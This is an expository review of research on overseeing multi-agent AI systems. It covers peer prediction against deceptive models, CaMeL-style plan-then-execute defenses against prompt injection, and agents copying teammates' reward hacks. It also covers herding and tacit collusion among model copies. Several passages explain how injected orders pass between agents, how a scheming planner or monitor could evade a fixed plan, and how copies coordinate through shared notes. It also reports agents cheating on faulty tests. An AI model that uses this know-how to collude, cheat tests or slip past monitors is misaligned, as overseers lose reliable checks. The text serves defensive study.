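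Small experts were often better than large ones at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Direct grading did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the grader's size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on what A tells it because it can't work out the answer alone, so a false answer harms its prediction more.

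Performance was uneven, however. The honest participant outscored its deceptive counterpart on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Average scores rose with accuracy across areas of mathematics (a correlation of 0.80), but were almost unrelated to it in the humanities (0.02) and fell with it in general knowledge (−0.56).

The paper has two main theorems. If all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts with varied views. Both theorems assume that a participant can distort its own answer but cannot coordinate with others through a shared cue, and Qiu and colleagues say that the theorems do not cover collusion.

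### When several participants deceive

An appendix to the paper gives first results for groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B in which one, two or three had instructions to deceive. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest participants. With two or three deceivers, the deceptive answers scored higher than the honest ones.

A smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, did better. Honest answers still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when there were three deceivers. Qiu and colleagues also asked what a single participant would gain by changing its answer while the others kept theirs. With this expert, being honest gave the participant a higher score overall in every group, even when most of the others were deceptive.

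These deceivers followed the same instruction but answered separately, so they couldn't agree on one false answer. A group that had agreed on one should be harder to catch, because each false answer would make the others easier to predict. In another test, the group contained honest and deceptive versions of three different models, and small experts could still tell the honest versions from the deceptive ones. Peer prediction therefore doesn't always need an honest majority, but no one has yet proved how many deceivers it can tolerate.

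Qiu and colleagues suggest looking for a guarantee like the one some computer networks have, that they will keep working as long as the share of faulty machines stays below a fixed limit. Such a limit would not help an overseer much if the monitors were all copies of one model and likely to deceive together.

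## Fixing a plan before seeing the data

Peer prediction scores what agents report, but many agents also send emails, move files and run code, and a locked report can't undo any harm those actions have already caused. An overseer can instead make such an agent commit to its actions in advance. In a plan-then-execute agent, a planner writes the steps of a task before reading anything untrusted, and a separate program keeps the agent from departing from those steps.

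Security researchers developed this design to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent obeys them as if the user had written them. Most agents are vulnerable because they choose each step after reading the result of the previous one. A message from a colluding agent can change what the receiving agent does in the same way.

### How CaMeL works

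The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on the messaging service Slack, an example that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) use in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* A single CaMeL agent would handle it as follows:

1. A language model, the planner, reads the request and a description of the available tools. It sees none of the applicants' data.
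2. The planner writes a short program that queries the database, has the result summarized and sends the summary to Julie.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the database's reply in a variable that the planner never reads.
4. A second language model, which has no tools, reads the reply and returns a summary.
5. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check a security policy, such as a ban on emailing private data to people who may not read it.

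If an applicant's record contains an instruction to email everything to an outside address, the instruction may influence the second model, but that model cannot send email, and the program has no step that does. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, but the policies in step 5 limit the damage corrupted values can do.

Debenedetti and his co-authors tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, with malicious instructions planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defense.

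Later tests also found that CaMeL stops attacks, but they found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL again stopped every attack but completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent, which completed 63.5%. Some of the variation comes from how capable the planner is. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

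### When one agent's data becomes another's orders

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the job-applicant task to three CaMeL agents: one queried the database, one sent messages, and an orchestrator gave both their instructions. The attacker had planted an order in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator passed it along as data without showing it to their planners. But the orchestrator then wrote "Send this summary to Julie" to the messaging agent and pasted in the summary, which included the planted order. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole message as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

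They prove that the problem arises in any system where multiple agents can pass results to one another and at least one tool returns untrusted data. In every such system, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan. Their remedy splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables, and the receiving planner reads only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

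On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and never with the new message format. These rates are averages over five models, whose results differed greatly. With no defense, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, though stronger attacks might have worked on GPT-5.5.

### Stating the guarantee precisely

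CaMeL provides control-flow integrity, which means that every action the agent takes belongs to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The plan can branch. For example, if the plan is to tell the user when the database is empty and otherwise send the summary, untrusted data can determine which branch runs but cannot add a third.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for agents written in a language it introduces. Unless the program contains an explicit exception, changing the untrusted data cannot change what a trusted observer sees, apart from whether the program finishes. The paper also reports leaks in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might set a variable "rich" to true, then change it to false if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never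 marks the variable as secret, and a later step can reveal that the balance is high.

A useful agent has to let outside content influence it, so *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares it with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn from it only what some input would also have made the reference agent reveal. Under this definition, an assistant meant to send a calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can still be secure if an attacker can trick it into sending the calendar, but not if an attacker can trick it into sending a password reset code.

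Dongol proves that one rule is enough for any plan. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor must permanently remove every tool that an injected instruction could use. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that whether the model obeys it does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. It also assumes a trusted planner and does not cover systems of several agents. These last two limits matter most for coordinated scheming.

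### Planning for websites and screens

AgentDojo's tools have fixed, documented functions, but websites are harder to plan for because many actions appear only after earlier clicks. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a catalog of each site's functions by hand. Their agent, Baya, uses the catalog to write and test a complete program before it touches the live site. They compared Baya with agents that chose one step at a time, including one that had the same catalog.

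| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced it | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| Step by step, with catalog | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
| Step by step, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

Fixing the plan made this agent more successful as well as safer, perhaps because language models are better at writing one program than at making dozens of separate choices. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, the step-by-step agent with the catalog did better on both shopping sites. The attack figures count any influence on the agent's behavior, but attackers almost never reached their final goal, even against the step-by-step agents.

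*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner has to prepare for everything the screen might show, so an average plan has about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The extra branches give an attacker more ways to steer the agent. Most plans include a step that closes any cookie notice, so an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it. The agent is still following its plan, but the attacker has chosen the branch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) therefore treats keeping to the plan and keeping to the outcomes the user authorized as separate requirements.

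### What a fixed plan does about scheming

The monitor M1, which has to check worker W1's refund program, might plan to run 200 test refunds, count the payments and report any refund that was paid twice. If W1 leaves a note in the code asking M1 to skip the large refunds, M1's planner never reads it and the interpreter runs all 200 tests. A message on the package registry could not have led an agent held to a plan like this to join the attack on Hugging Face, unless the plan already allowed for that.

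The overseer can also compare M1's actions with the plan. Gong and Deng (2026) automate this comparison in *PlanGuard*, which lets an agent choose its steps freely but checks each tool call against a list that an isolated planner made from the user's request alone. When they told the agent to obey any command it found, attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without the check and never with it. Exact matching also blocked many harmless actions, with false alarm rates of 27% and 38% on the two halves of the test. Some were blocked over trivial differences, such as "lastweek" for "last_week". When a tool was on the list but its settings differed, they had a language model judge whether the difference was harmless, which cut false alarms to 1.49% overall.

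That second check would be weaker against a schemer. The judging model reads the agent's stated reasons, which a scheming agent could invent. The judge and the agent were also both DeepSeek-V3.2, so they might share a goal.

A fixed plan offers no protection if M1's planner aims to let W1's program pass. The planner could choose 200 test refunds that all avoid the fault, and the interpreter would run them as planned. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that a person or a second model check each plan before it runs, and that the second model differ from the planner to avoid repeating its mistakes. The same precaution makes sense against collusion.

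A scheming planner has not seen the payment log, so to fit its lie to the evidence it would have to write a branch such as "if the log shows a double payment, blame the network", which someone reading the plan would notice. It can avoid this by writing a vague step such as "explain any anomalies", which leaves the model that carries out the plan free to make up an explanation after seeing the log. Dishonest debaters gained the same freedom by using ambiguous words.

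The second model inside a CaMeL agent could scheme too. It has no tools, but it supplies the values that determine which branch of the plan runs, so it could falsely report that no refund was paid twice. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model in both roles, as many developers probably would. Using a trusted program to count the payments would prevent this false report, but there may be no such program for tasks that need judgment.

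### Evidence from preregistration in science

Scientists have decades of experience with fixing a plan before seeing the data. A researcher who measures many outcomes can report whichever one looks best. If a useless drug is tested on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To guard against this kind of selective reporting, researchers can preregister a study, which means publishing the hypothesis and the method, ideally including the analysis, before collecting the data.

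*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had registered in advance, and all of the later ones had.

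Registration began for every trial at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, so a new drug could add less benefit, and earlier trials may already have found the most effective treatments. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations, since the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and industry funding was unrelated to success. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Researchers free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results could have presented many of those trials as successes.

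In a stricter format, the Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because researchers doubted the original findings, but even among those that tested new ideas the figure was only 50%. Researchers may still choose the format for riskier hypotheses. The format also guarantees publication whatever the result, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fixing the plan from the effect of removing the reward for a positive finding.

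Preregistering a study seems to change little unless the registration comes with a detailed analysis plan. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines 15,992 test results from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. When researchers adjust their analyses to reach statistical significance, suspiciously many results fall just past the threshold. Preregistered studies overall were not meaningfully better than the others, but those with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less of this distortion. Researchers usually chose whether to write such a plan, so some of the difference may be due to more careful researchers choosing to write one.

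Results in psychology are similar. In *Preregistration in Practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 related ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they reported positive results about as often, and their effects were about as large.

### How specific and how enforceable a plan must be

Registry entries in the economics trials were binding, since nobody could backdate or quietly replace them, but they were often too vague to rule anything out. An AI monitor's plan would need as much detail as a complete analysis plan. It would have to specify which tests to run, on which inputs, what result counts as a fault, and what happens if a test fails to run. A plan to "check the program for serious problems" would leave all of these choices open.

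Dongol gives an example of how a few words can matter a lot. Alice approves each email her agent sends. If her approval covers the next email whatever it contains, an injected instruction can make the agent send her private data before it sends the reply she had in mind. If her approval covers only the exact text she read, the instruction can't make the agent send anything else. Even then, an attacker who times the reply may learn whether the private data matched it.

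Attacks also succeed more often when users' requests are vague. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted banking tasks by how much they left for the agent to decide. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defense, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open tasks and 13.9% on fully specified ones. The tasks may have differed in other ways, but success rates followed the same order in most of the other comparisons.

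A detailed plan still needs someone to enforce it. Leading medical journals have required trial registration since 2005, yet Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) found in *COMPare* that 58 of 67 trials in five top journals left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. They wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. Registered Reports enforce the plan better because reviewers have it when they read the finished paper.

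CaMeL's interpreter is stricter than any journal because it blocks departures from the plan instead of objecting afterward. But it can enforce only the parts of a plan that are written as tool calls and conditions. It can ensure that M1 runs 200 tests, though not that M1 describes a failed test honestly. Preregistration has the same limit, because a scientist can follow a registered plan exactly and still fabricate data.

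A registered plan, like a published hash, doesn't show whether its author had already seen the data. A scientist can register a study after looking at the results, and a planner may already know what is in the payment log from saved memory or an accomplice's message. The overseer therefore has to control what the planner can read before it registers a plan.

### The cost of committing too early

An agent with a fixed plan cannot respond to unexpected results. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this. Sometimes the result of one step showed that the agent needed another step, which the program did not contain. In other cases, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without accounting for the change. The screen-using agent that Foerster and colleagues built kept up to 57% of a frontier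 model's performance when they counted a task as done if any of five plans succeeded. With one plan, it kept 28%.

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. The steps are in the email, so an agent that refuses to take instructions from emails cannot do the task. Investigating a suspected scheme may be similar, since what an investigator finds first often determines where to look next.

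Letting the agent revise its plan recovers some of this flexibility but weakens the commitment. Baya can rewrite a failed program up to three times, and its planner sees only error messages that contain no content from the site, but even the fact that a program failed can reveal information. Garby and colleagues point out that each time CaMeL's policy blocks a program and the system tries again, the planner's side can learn one more yes-or-no fact about data it is not supposed to see. An overseer who allows revisions should therefore limit their number and keep the original plan, so that any change is visible.

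Agents can also settle on one reading of a task without being required to. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions ten times each by searching for documents. They compared the model's internal activity at the fourth step across each question's ten runs. When it was similar, the runs also tended to take a similar number of steps in total. Much of this correlation arose because the runs had found the same documents.

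Mehta and Datta then told the agent, partway through, to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. Its behavior varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but not significantly less than with no added instruction. Accuracy did not improve, at 90.8% with the instruction to commit and 92.3% with no added instruction. They also could not use internal similarity to tell a sound early choice from a bad one. On 21 of the 94 questions they could analyze, the agent gave the same answer in most of its runs and was nearly always wrong, yet its internal activity looked as settled as when it was right.

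## What agents do when they see each other, and when they do not

Commitment rules are based on the assumption that agents act more independently when they can't see one another's work. In 2026, several groups tested this by giving language models the same task when they could see other agents and when they couldn't. Other groups measured how well copies of a model coordinate without contact.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

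In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent could cheat by making its program return whatever the faulty test expected. Most of the 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated.

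Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models reacted the same way. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% when the record contained a single accepted cheat, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

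When agents see an accepted cheat, they learn both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Permission clearly matters, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also read one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance. But most agents still copied the cheat, so the example itself seems to matter too. Catching a cheat also does not stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat.

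Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first copies appeared, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent, compared with 12% when those agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

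These results imply that hiding teammates' work would prevent most of the copying, but Vaid did not test that remedy. Vaid compared agents that saw a cheat with agents that saw an empty record or honest work, but did not close the record partway through to see whether the cheating stopped. Vaid also leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats would be enough.

Hiding the record would not stop all cheating either. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without it. Many of the agents who read the sentence separately drew the same conclusion from it.

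### Herding and shared mistakes

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, directly tested what happens when agents cannot see each other's choices. They adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. In the new version, 168,480 agents running on 13 models chose among 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and recommended any it liked. Only some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had.

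When agents could not see the counts, two random halves of the same population recommended the songs in almost identical proportions. When they could, separate runs of the same model ended up with different favorites, because songs that took an early lead tended to keep it. When the songs were also listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. This was true for all 13 models.

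People herd too, but in Music Lab they herded less than the models. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, seeing counts shifted the models' choices from their independent ones about nine times as far as it shifted people's, and about four times as far when the list was sorted by popularity. In 15 of 16 runs, people's choices also drifted back toward the songs that independent listeners preferred, while the models showed no consistent correction.

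The comparison with people is rough, because they listened to music and downloaded it, whereas the models read lyrics and made recommendations. Reasoning models herded much less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was in order of popularity. Models do not always follow a crowd more readily than people do. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that, on tasks with right answers, the six models that usually solved them gave in to the group 10.4% of the time. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, people facing a unanimous group gave in 32% of the time. However, each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, which are the ones where a second opinion would be most useful to an overseer.

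Agents that debate also lose much of their independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer a question. The copies then either read one another's responses or reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Nothing else differed, so this too directly tests the effect of hiding outputs. They ran the experiment on three open models, each with fewer than ten billion parameters.

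To measure independence, they calculated how strongly the copies' successes and failures went together. If *ρ* is the correlation between whether one copy is right and whether another is, three copies are worth

3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

independent voters. The result is 3 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate, the three copies were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters. Copies that reconsidered alone were worth between 1.70 and 2.10.

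Even in three-round debates, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when they reflected alone. But debate also raised accuracy over a simple vote on the first answers, by about one percentage point in two of the models and by an uncertain amount in the third.

Reading the debate might not show an overseer why agents changed their answers. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after they had read the others' responses but before they had written any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of these agents already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning in a debate may therefore justify a choice the agent made as soon as it saw the others' responses.

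### What agents lose by not seeing each other

Agents can correct one another's mistakes as well as spread them, so isolating them could make a group less accurate. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found no such loss of accuracy. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions and answered again where they disagreed. Their majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether they reconsidered alone or read the others' full reasoning, but sharing the reasoning used 57% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

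They also found that agents sometimes change their answers without conforming. When asked to reconsider the disputed questions without seeing anyone else's answers, agents changed 37% of their own. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to another agent's answer when they could see what the others had chosen. Those 960 switches corrected 349 mistakes, introduced 295 and replaced one wrong answer with another 316 times, for a net gain of only 54 correct answers.

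An overseer could let agents see each other's answers but tell them to resist group pressure. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tried this with 23 open models. When a model learned that four others all favored the same wrong answer, it gave up 22.8% of its correct answers on a broad knowledge test and 71.0% on a test of obscure facts. On the broad test, the best instruction from earlier research helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers, but also made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correct answer from the group. Asking models to reason step by step improved both figures, but only on subjects where they could work out the answer themselves.

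An overseer can avoid much of this trade-off by recording each agent's answer before that agent sees the others' answers. The first answers remain independent evidence, and the agents can still correct themselves afterward.

Copies of one model are not fully independent, though. The three copies that Batra and colleagues kept apart were equivalent to only about two independent voters. That figure covers only questions on which the copies initially disagreed, so it leaves out every mistake that all three made from the start.

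### Making the same choice without contact

Suppose two people in separate rooms must each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. If they choose at random, they match 1% of the time. People do much better, because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. Every matching pair is a Nash equilibrium with the same prize, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer one number to another. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to such choices, now called focal points or Schelling points. A focal point is an option that stands out to everyone for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

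*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier human experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players had to pick any option, guess what someone else would pick, or try to match another player. The score was based on the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer.

When told simply to pick an option, seven open models agreed with each other more often than people did. They lost most of this lead when the aim was to match, doing about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often used cultural associations, while the models relied more on cues such as an option's position in the middle of a range. Prompting the models to choose the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to the human level or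 above.

More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, which is useless when each player sees the list in a different order. Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family coordinated much better than a mixed group.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and exact copies of 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When matching earned a reward, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When differing earned a reward, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models often tried to differ by choosing something obscure, but their copies chose the same thing. An overseer who wants two copies to inspect different parts of a program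 therefore cannot rely on telling them to spread out.

Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on its results. Copies seem to coordinate mainly because they are alike, whether or not they have been told so.

### From two copies to 128

Tan and colleagues' swarm study, the source of this account's terms "default salience" and "precedent", measured how this kind of coordination grows with the number of copies. Every copy of a model received the same four-question quiz and the answers to two of the questions. The copies could leave notes in a shared space but had no list of its contents, so one copy could find another's note only if both independently chose the same place. The instructions prohibited sharing answers and did not mention that the other participants were copies.

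The collusion rate is the share of missing answers that copies got right after reading another copy's note. The answers were random numbers, so a copy could not know them from training. Averaged over five models, the rate rose from 17% with two copies to 39% with 16 copies, and to 56% with 128. At 128 copies, it ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

Much of this growth occurs because a copy needs to find only one useful note, and more copies leave more notes. Suppose each copy with the answer has a 40% chance of leaving it in a particular place. Half the copies that need the answer look there, and the other half look where no copy leaves anything. If one copy has the answer, the collusion rate is 20%. If eight have it, the copies looking in the right place find it 1 − 0.6⁸ = 98% of the time, so the rate rises to 49%. It then levels off, because the other half never find a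 note.

Tan and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict how larger groups would behave from how pairs behaved. For groups of up to 16 copies, the predictions were typically within two percentage points of the actual results. In groups of more than 16, most models colluded more than predicted.

| Copies | Qwen3-8B, predicted | Qwen3-8B, measured | Gemma 3 27B, predicted | Gemma 3 27B, measured |
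|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% | 52.0% |
| 16 | 56.2% | 58.4% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 32 | 63.2% | 70.0% | 77.6% | 80.4% |
| 128 | 75.3% | 86.5% | 79.0% | 93.2% |

The study separates default salience from precedent by comparing pairs with larger groups. A copy in a pair has seen almost nothing that another copy did, so its choices reflect default salience, meaning what stands out to it from its training and instructions. If the same tendencies explain what a group of 16 does, the larger group has added little beyond more copies. The excess in larger groups, beyond what those tendencies explain, suggests that copies are also responding to precedent, meaning what others have done.

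Notes from other copies affected the two models differently. Gemma copies were more likely to post an answer after reading many notes from others. To check that the notes were the cause, the researchers showed pairs of Gemma copies a real collection of notes from a group of 64. The proportion of copies that then posted their own answer rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large group. Qwen3-8B copies sometimes gave up on the shared space if they had found no notes from others there. In pairs, 23% of the copies that later lacked an answer gave up this way, but with 128 copies only 1% did, because almost all of them had found notes.

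By contrast, copies that had not yet read anything behaved almost the same in groups of every size. Gemma copies in that position shared their answers 93 to 98% of the time, whether there were two copies or 128.

A rule that makes agents commit before they observe can remove precedent, which depends on seeing what others have done, but it can't remove default salience, which every copy has before it sees anything. In this game, a strict rule would also stop the collusion, because if all the copies had to submit their answers before reading any notes, they would have to guess the answers they lacked.

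However, some agents can collude without reading each other's reports, so sealing the reports doesn't stop them. If two monitors both aim to get a faulty program approved, each only has to write "pass". If they also need to invent a harmless explanation for a double payment, two copies of the same model may both blame the network because that is the first excuse each one generates.

Prohibiting collusion reduces it in some models. In groups of 16, removing the rule against sharing raised the collusion rate in 8 of the 14 models tested, by 7 to 55 percentage points. But Gemma colluded 73% of the time with the rule in place and less often without it. More capable models did not collude more.

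### Mixing different models

If copies coordinate because they are alike, an overseer can use different models instead. Tan and colleagues tested 11 groups that mixed copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma, with 4, 8 or 16 copies per group. Every mixed group colluded less than the average of the two single-model groups of the same size, weighted by each model's share. With eight copies of each model, the collusion rate was 59.8%, compared with a weighted average of 65.8%. Groups of 16 that contained three models fell 9 to 16 percentage points below the weighted average.

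The reason is that different models rarely made the same choice. Two Qwen copies matched 30% of the time and two Gemma copies 64%, but a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy matched only about 5% of the time. In an even mix, two copies drawn at random are both Qwen a quarter of the time, both Gemma a quarter of the time and one of each half the time. They therefore match at a rate of

¼ × 0.30 + ¼ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.05 ≈ 0.26,

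compared with an average of 0.47 for the single-model groups. In effect, mixing splits a large group into smaller ones. In a group with four copies of each model, the Qwen copies colluded 39.8% of the time, much like four Qwen copies on their own (36.9%).

A group of 16 Qwen copies colluded 58.4% of the time, slightly less than the even mix, so an overseer who knew which model colluded less could have done just as well by using only that one. Mixing is more useful when the overseer doesn't know which model that is, as is likely when the worry is about scheming.

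Models from different developers can also make similar choices. A Qwen3-32B copy and a Gemma copy matched 45% of the time, more often than two Qwen3-32B copies did (36%), although the figures for Qwen3-32B are based on few choices. In the experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did but more often than people did. An overseer should therefore measure how often two models make the same choices, and the same mistakes, before treating them as independent.

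### Randomness and memory

Agents could also become less alike by making some choices at random, but language models are poor at this. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model got better at avoiding each other's answers when they wrote a long list of possible answers and then chose one at random. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped. Even at extreme temperatures, the models were still better than people at giving matching answers and worse at giving different ones.

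In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tried giving each agent its own random number. In each round, eleven agents simultaneously chose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When only one agent ran on Pro, it had a small, uncertain advantage. When six did, the Pro agents tended to choose the same side and did worse than the Flash-Lite agents.

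In theory, private randomness should weaken this effect. If each agent replaces its choice with a coin toss with probability *r*, the correlation between two agents' choices falls to (1 − *r*)² of its original value, or a quarter when *r* is one half. In the experiment, the random numbers lowered the correlation in two of the three mixtures where the Pro agents had no advantage, but did not restore the advantage in any of them. The prompt let agents ignore the number, and few of their choices followed it. A scheming agent would have even less reason to use the number as intended. The experiment was a small pilot with one pair of models, but it suggests that an overseer should not leave the randomizing to the agents.

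The overseer's software can make the random choice instead, as it does when it draws the sample for an audit. This works for decisions such as which part of a program each copy inspects, or in what order, but not for the verdict, because a monitor that decides at random is useless.

Limiting agents' memory also helps, but only by weakening the influence of cheating they have already seen accepted. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%. That agrees with the code-checking experiment in which pairs stopped colluding once they lost all memory of earlier rounds.

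The same options still stand out to a fresh copy of the model by default. Wiping memories might even make copies more alike, because their different histories are one of the few ways they differ. Giving copies different instructions or background material might work better. Tan and colleagues found that removing one irrelevant item from Qwen3-8B's notes raised the share of copies that made the most common choice from 46.5% to 61.5%. Such a small change increased agreement, so other changes might reduce it. Ballestero and colleagues lowered agreement by giving models different personas. Nobody has shown that either approach would work against copies that were trying to stay coordinated.

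### Whether this is evidence about scheming

None of these agents had a hidden aim, so none of them was scheming by the definition used here. The agents recommending songs had nothing to gain by following the crowd. Others cheated on programming tests to pass them, but their code was in the record for teammates to read. The copies that shared quiz answers broke a rule, but there is no evidence that they were trying to deceive anyone. The 94% and 56% figures are therefore weak evidence of how often schemers would succeed.

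Schemers might do worse, because they would have to avoid leaving evidence and because a complicated plan is harder to agree on without contact than a single choice. Tan and colleagues cite other research in which models agreed less often when the target was as specific as an exact method of hiding messages.

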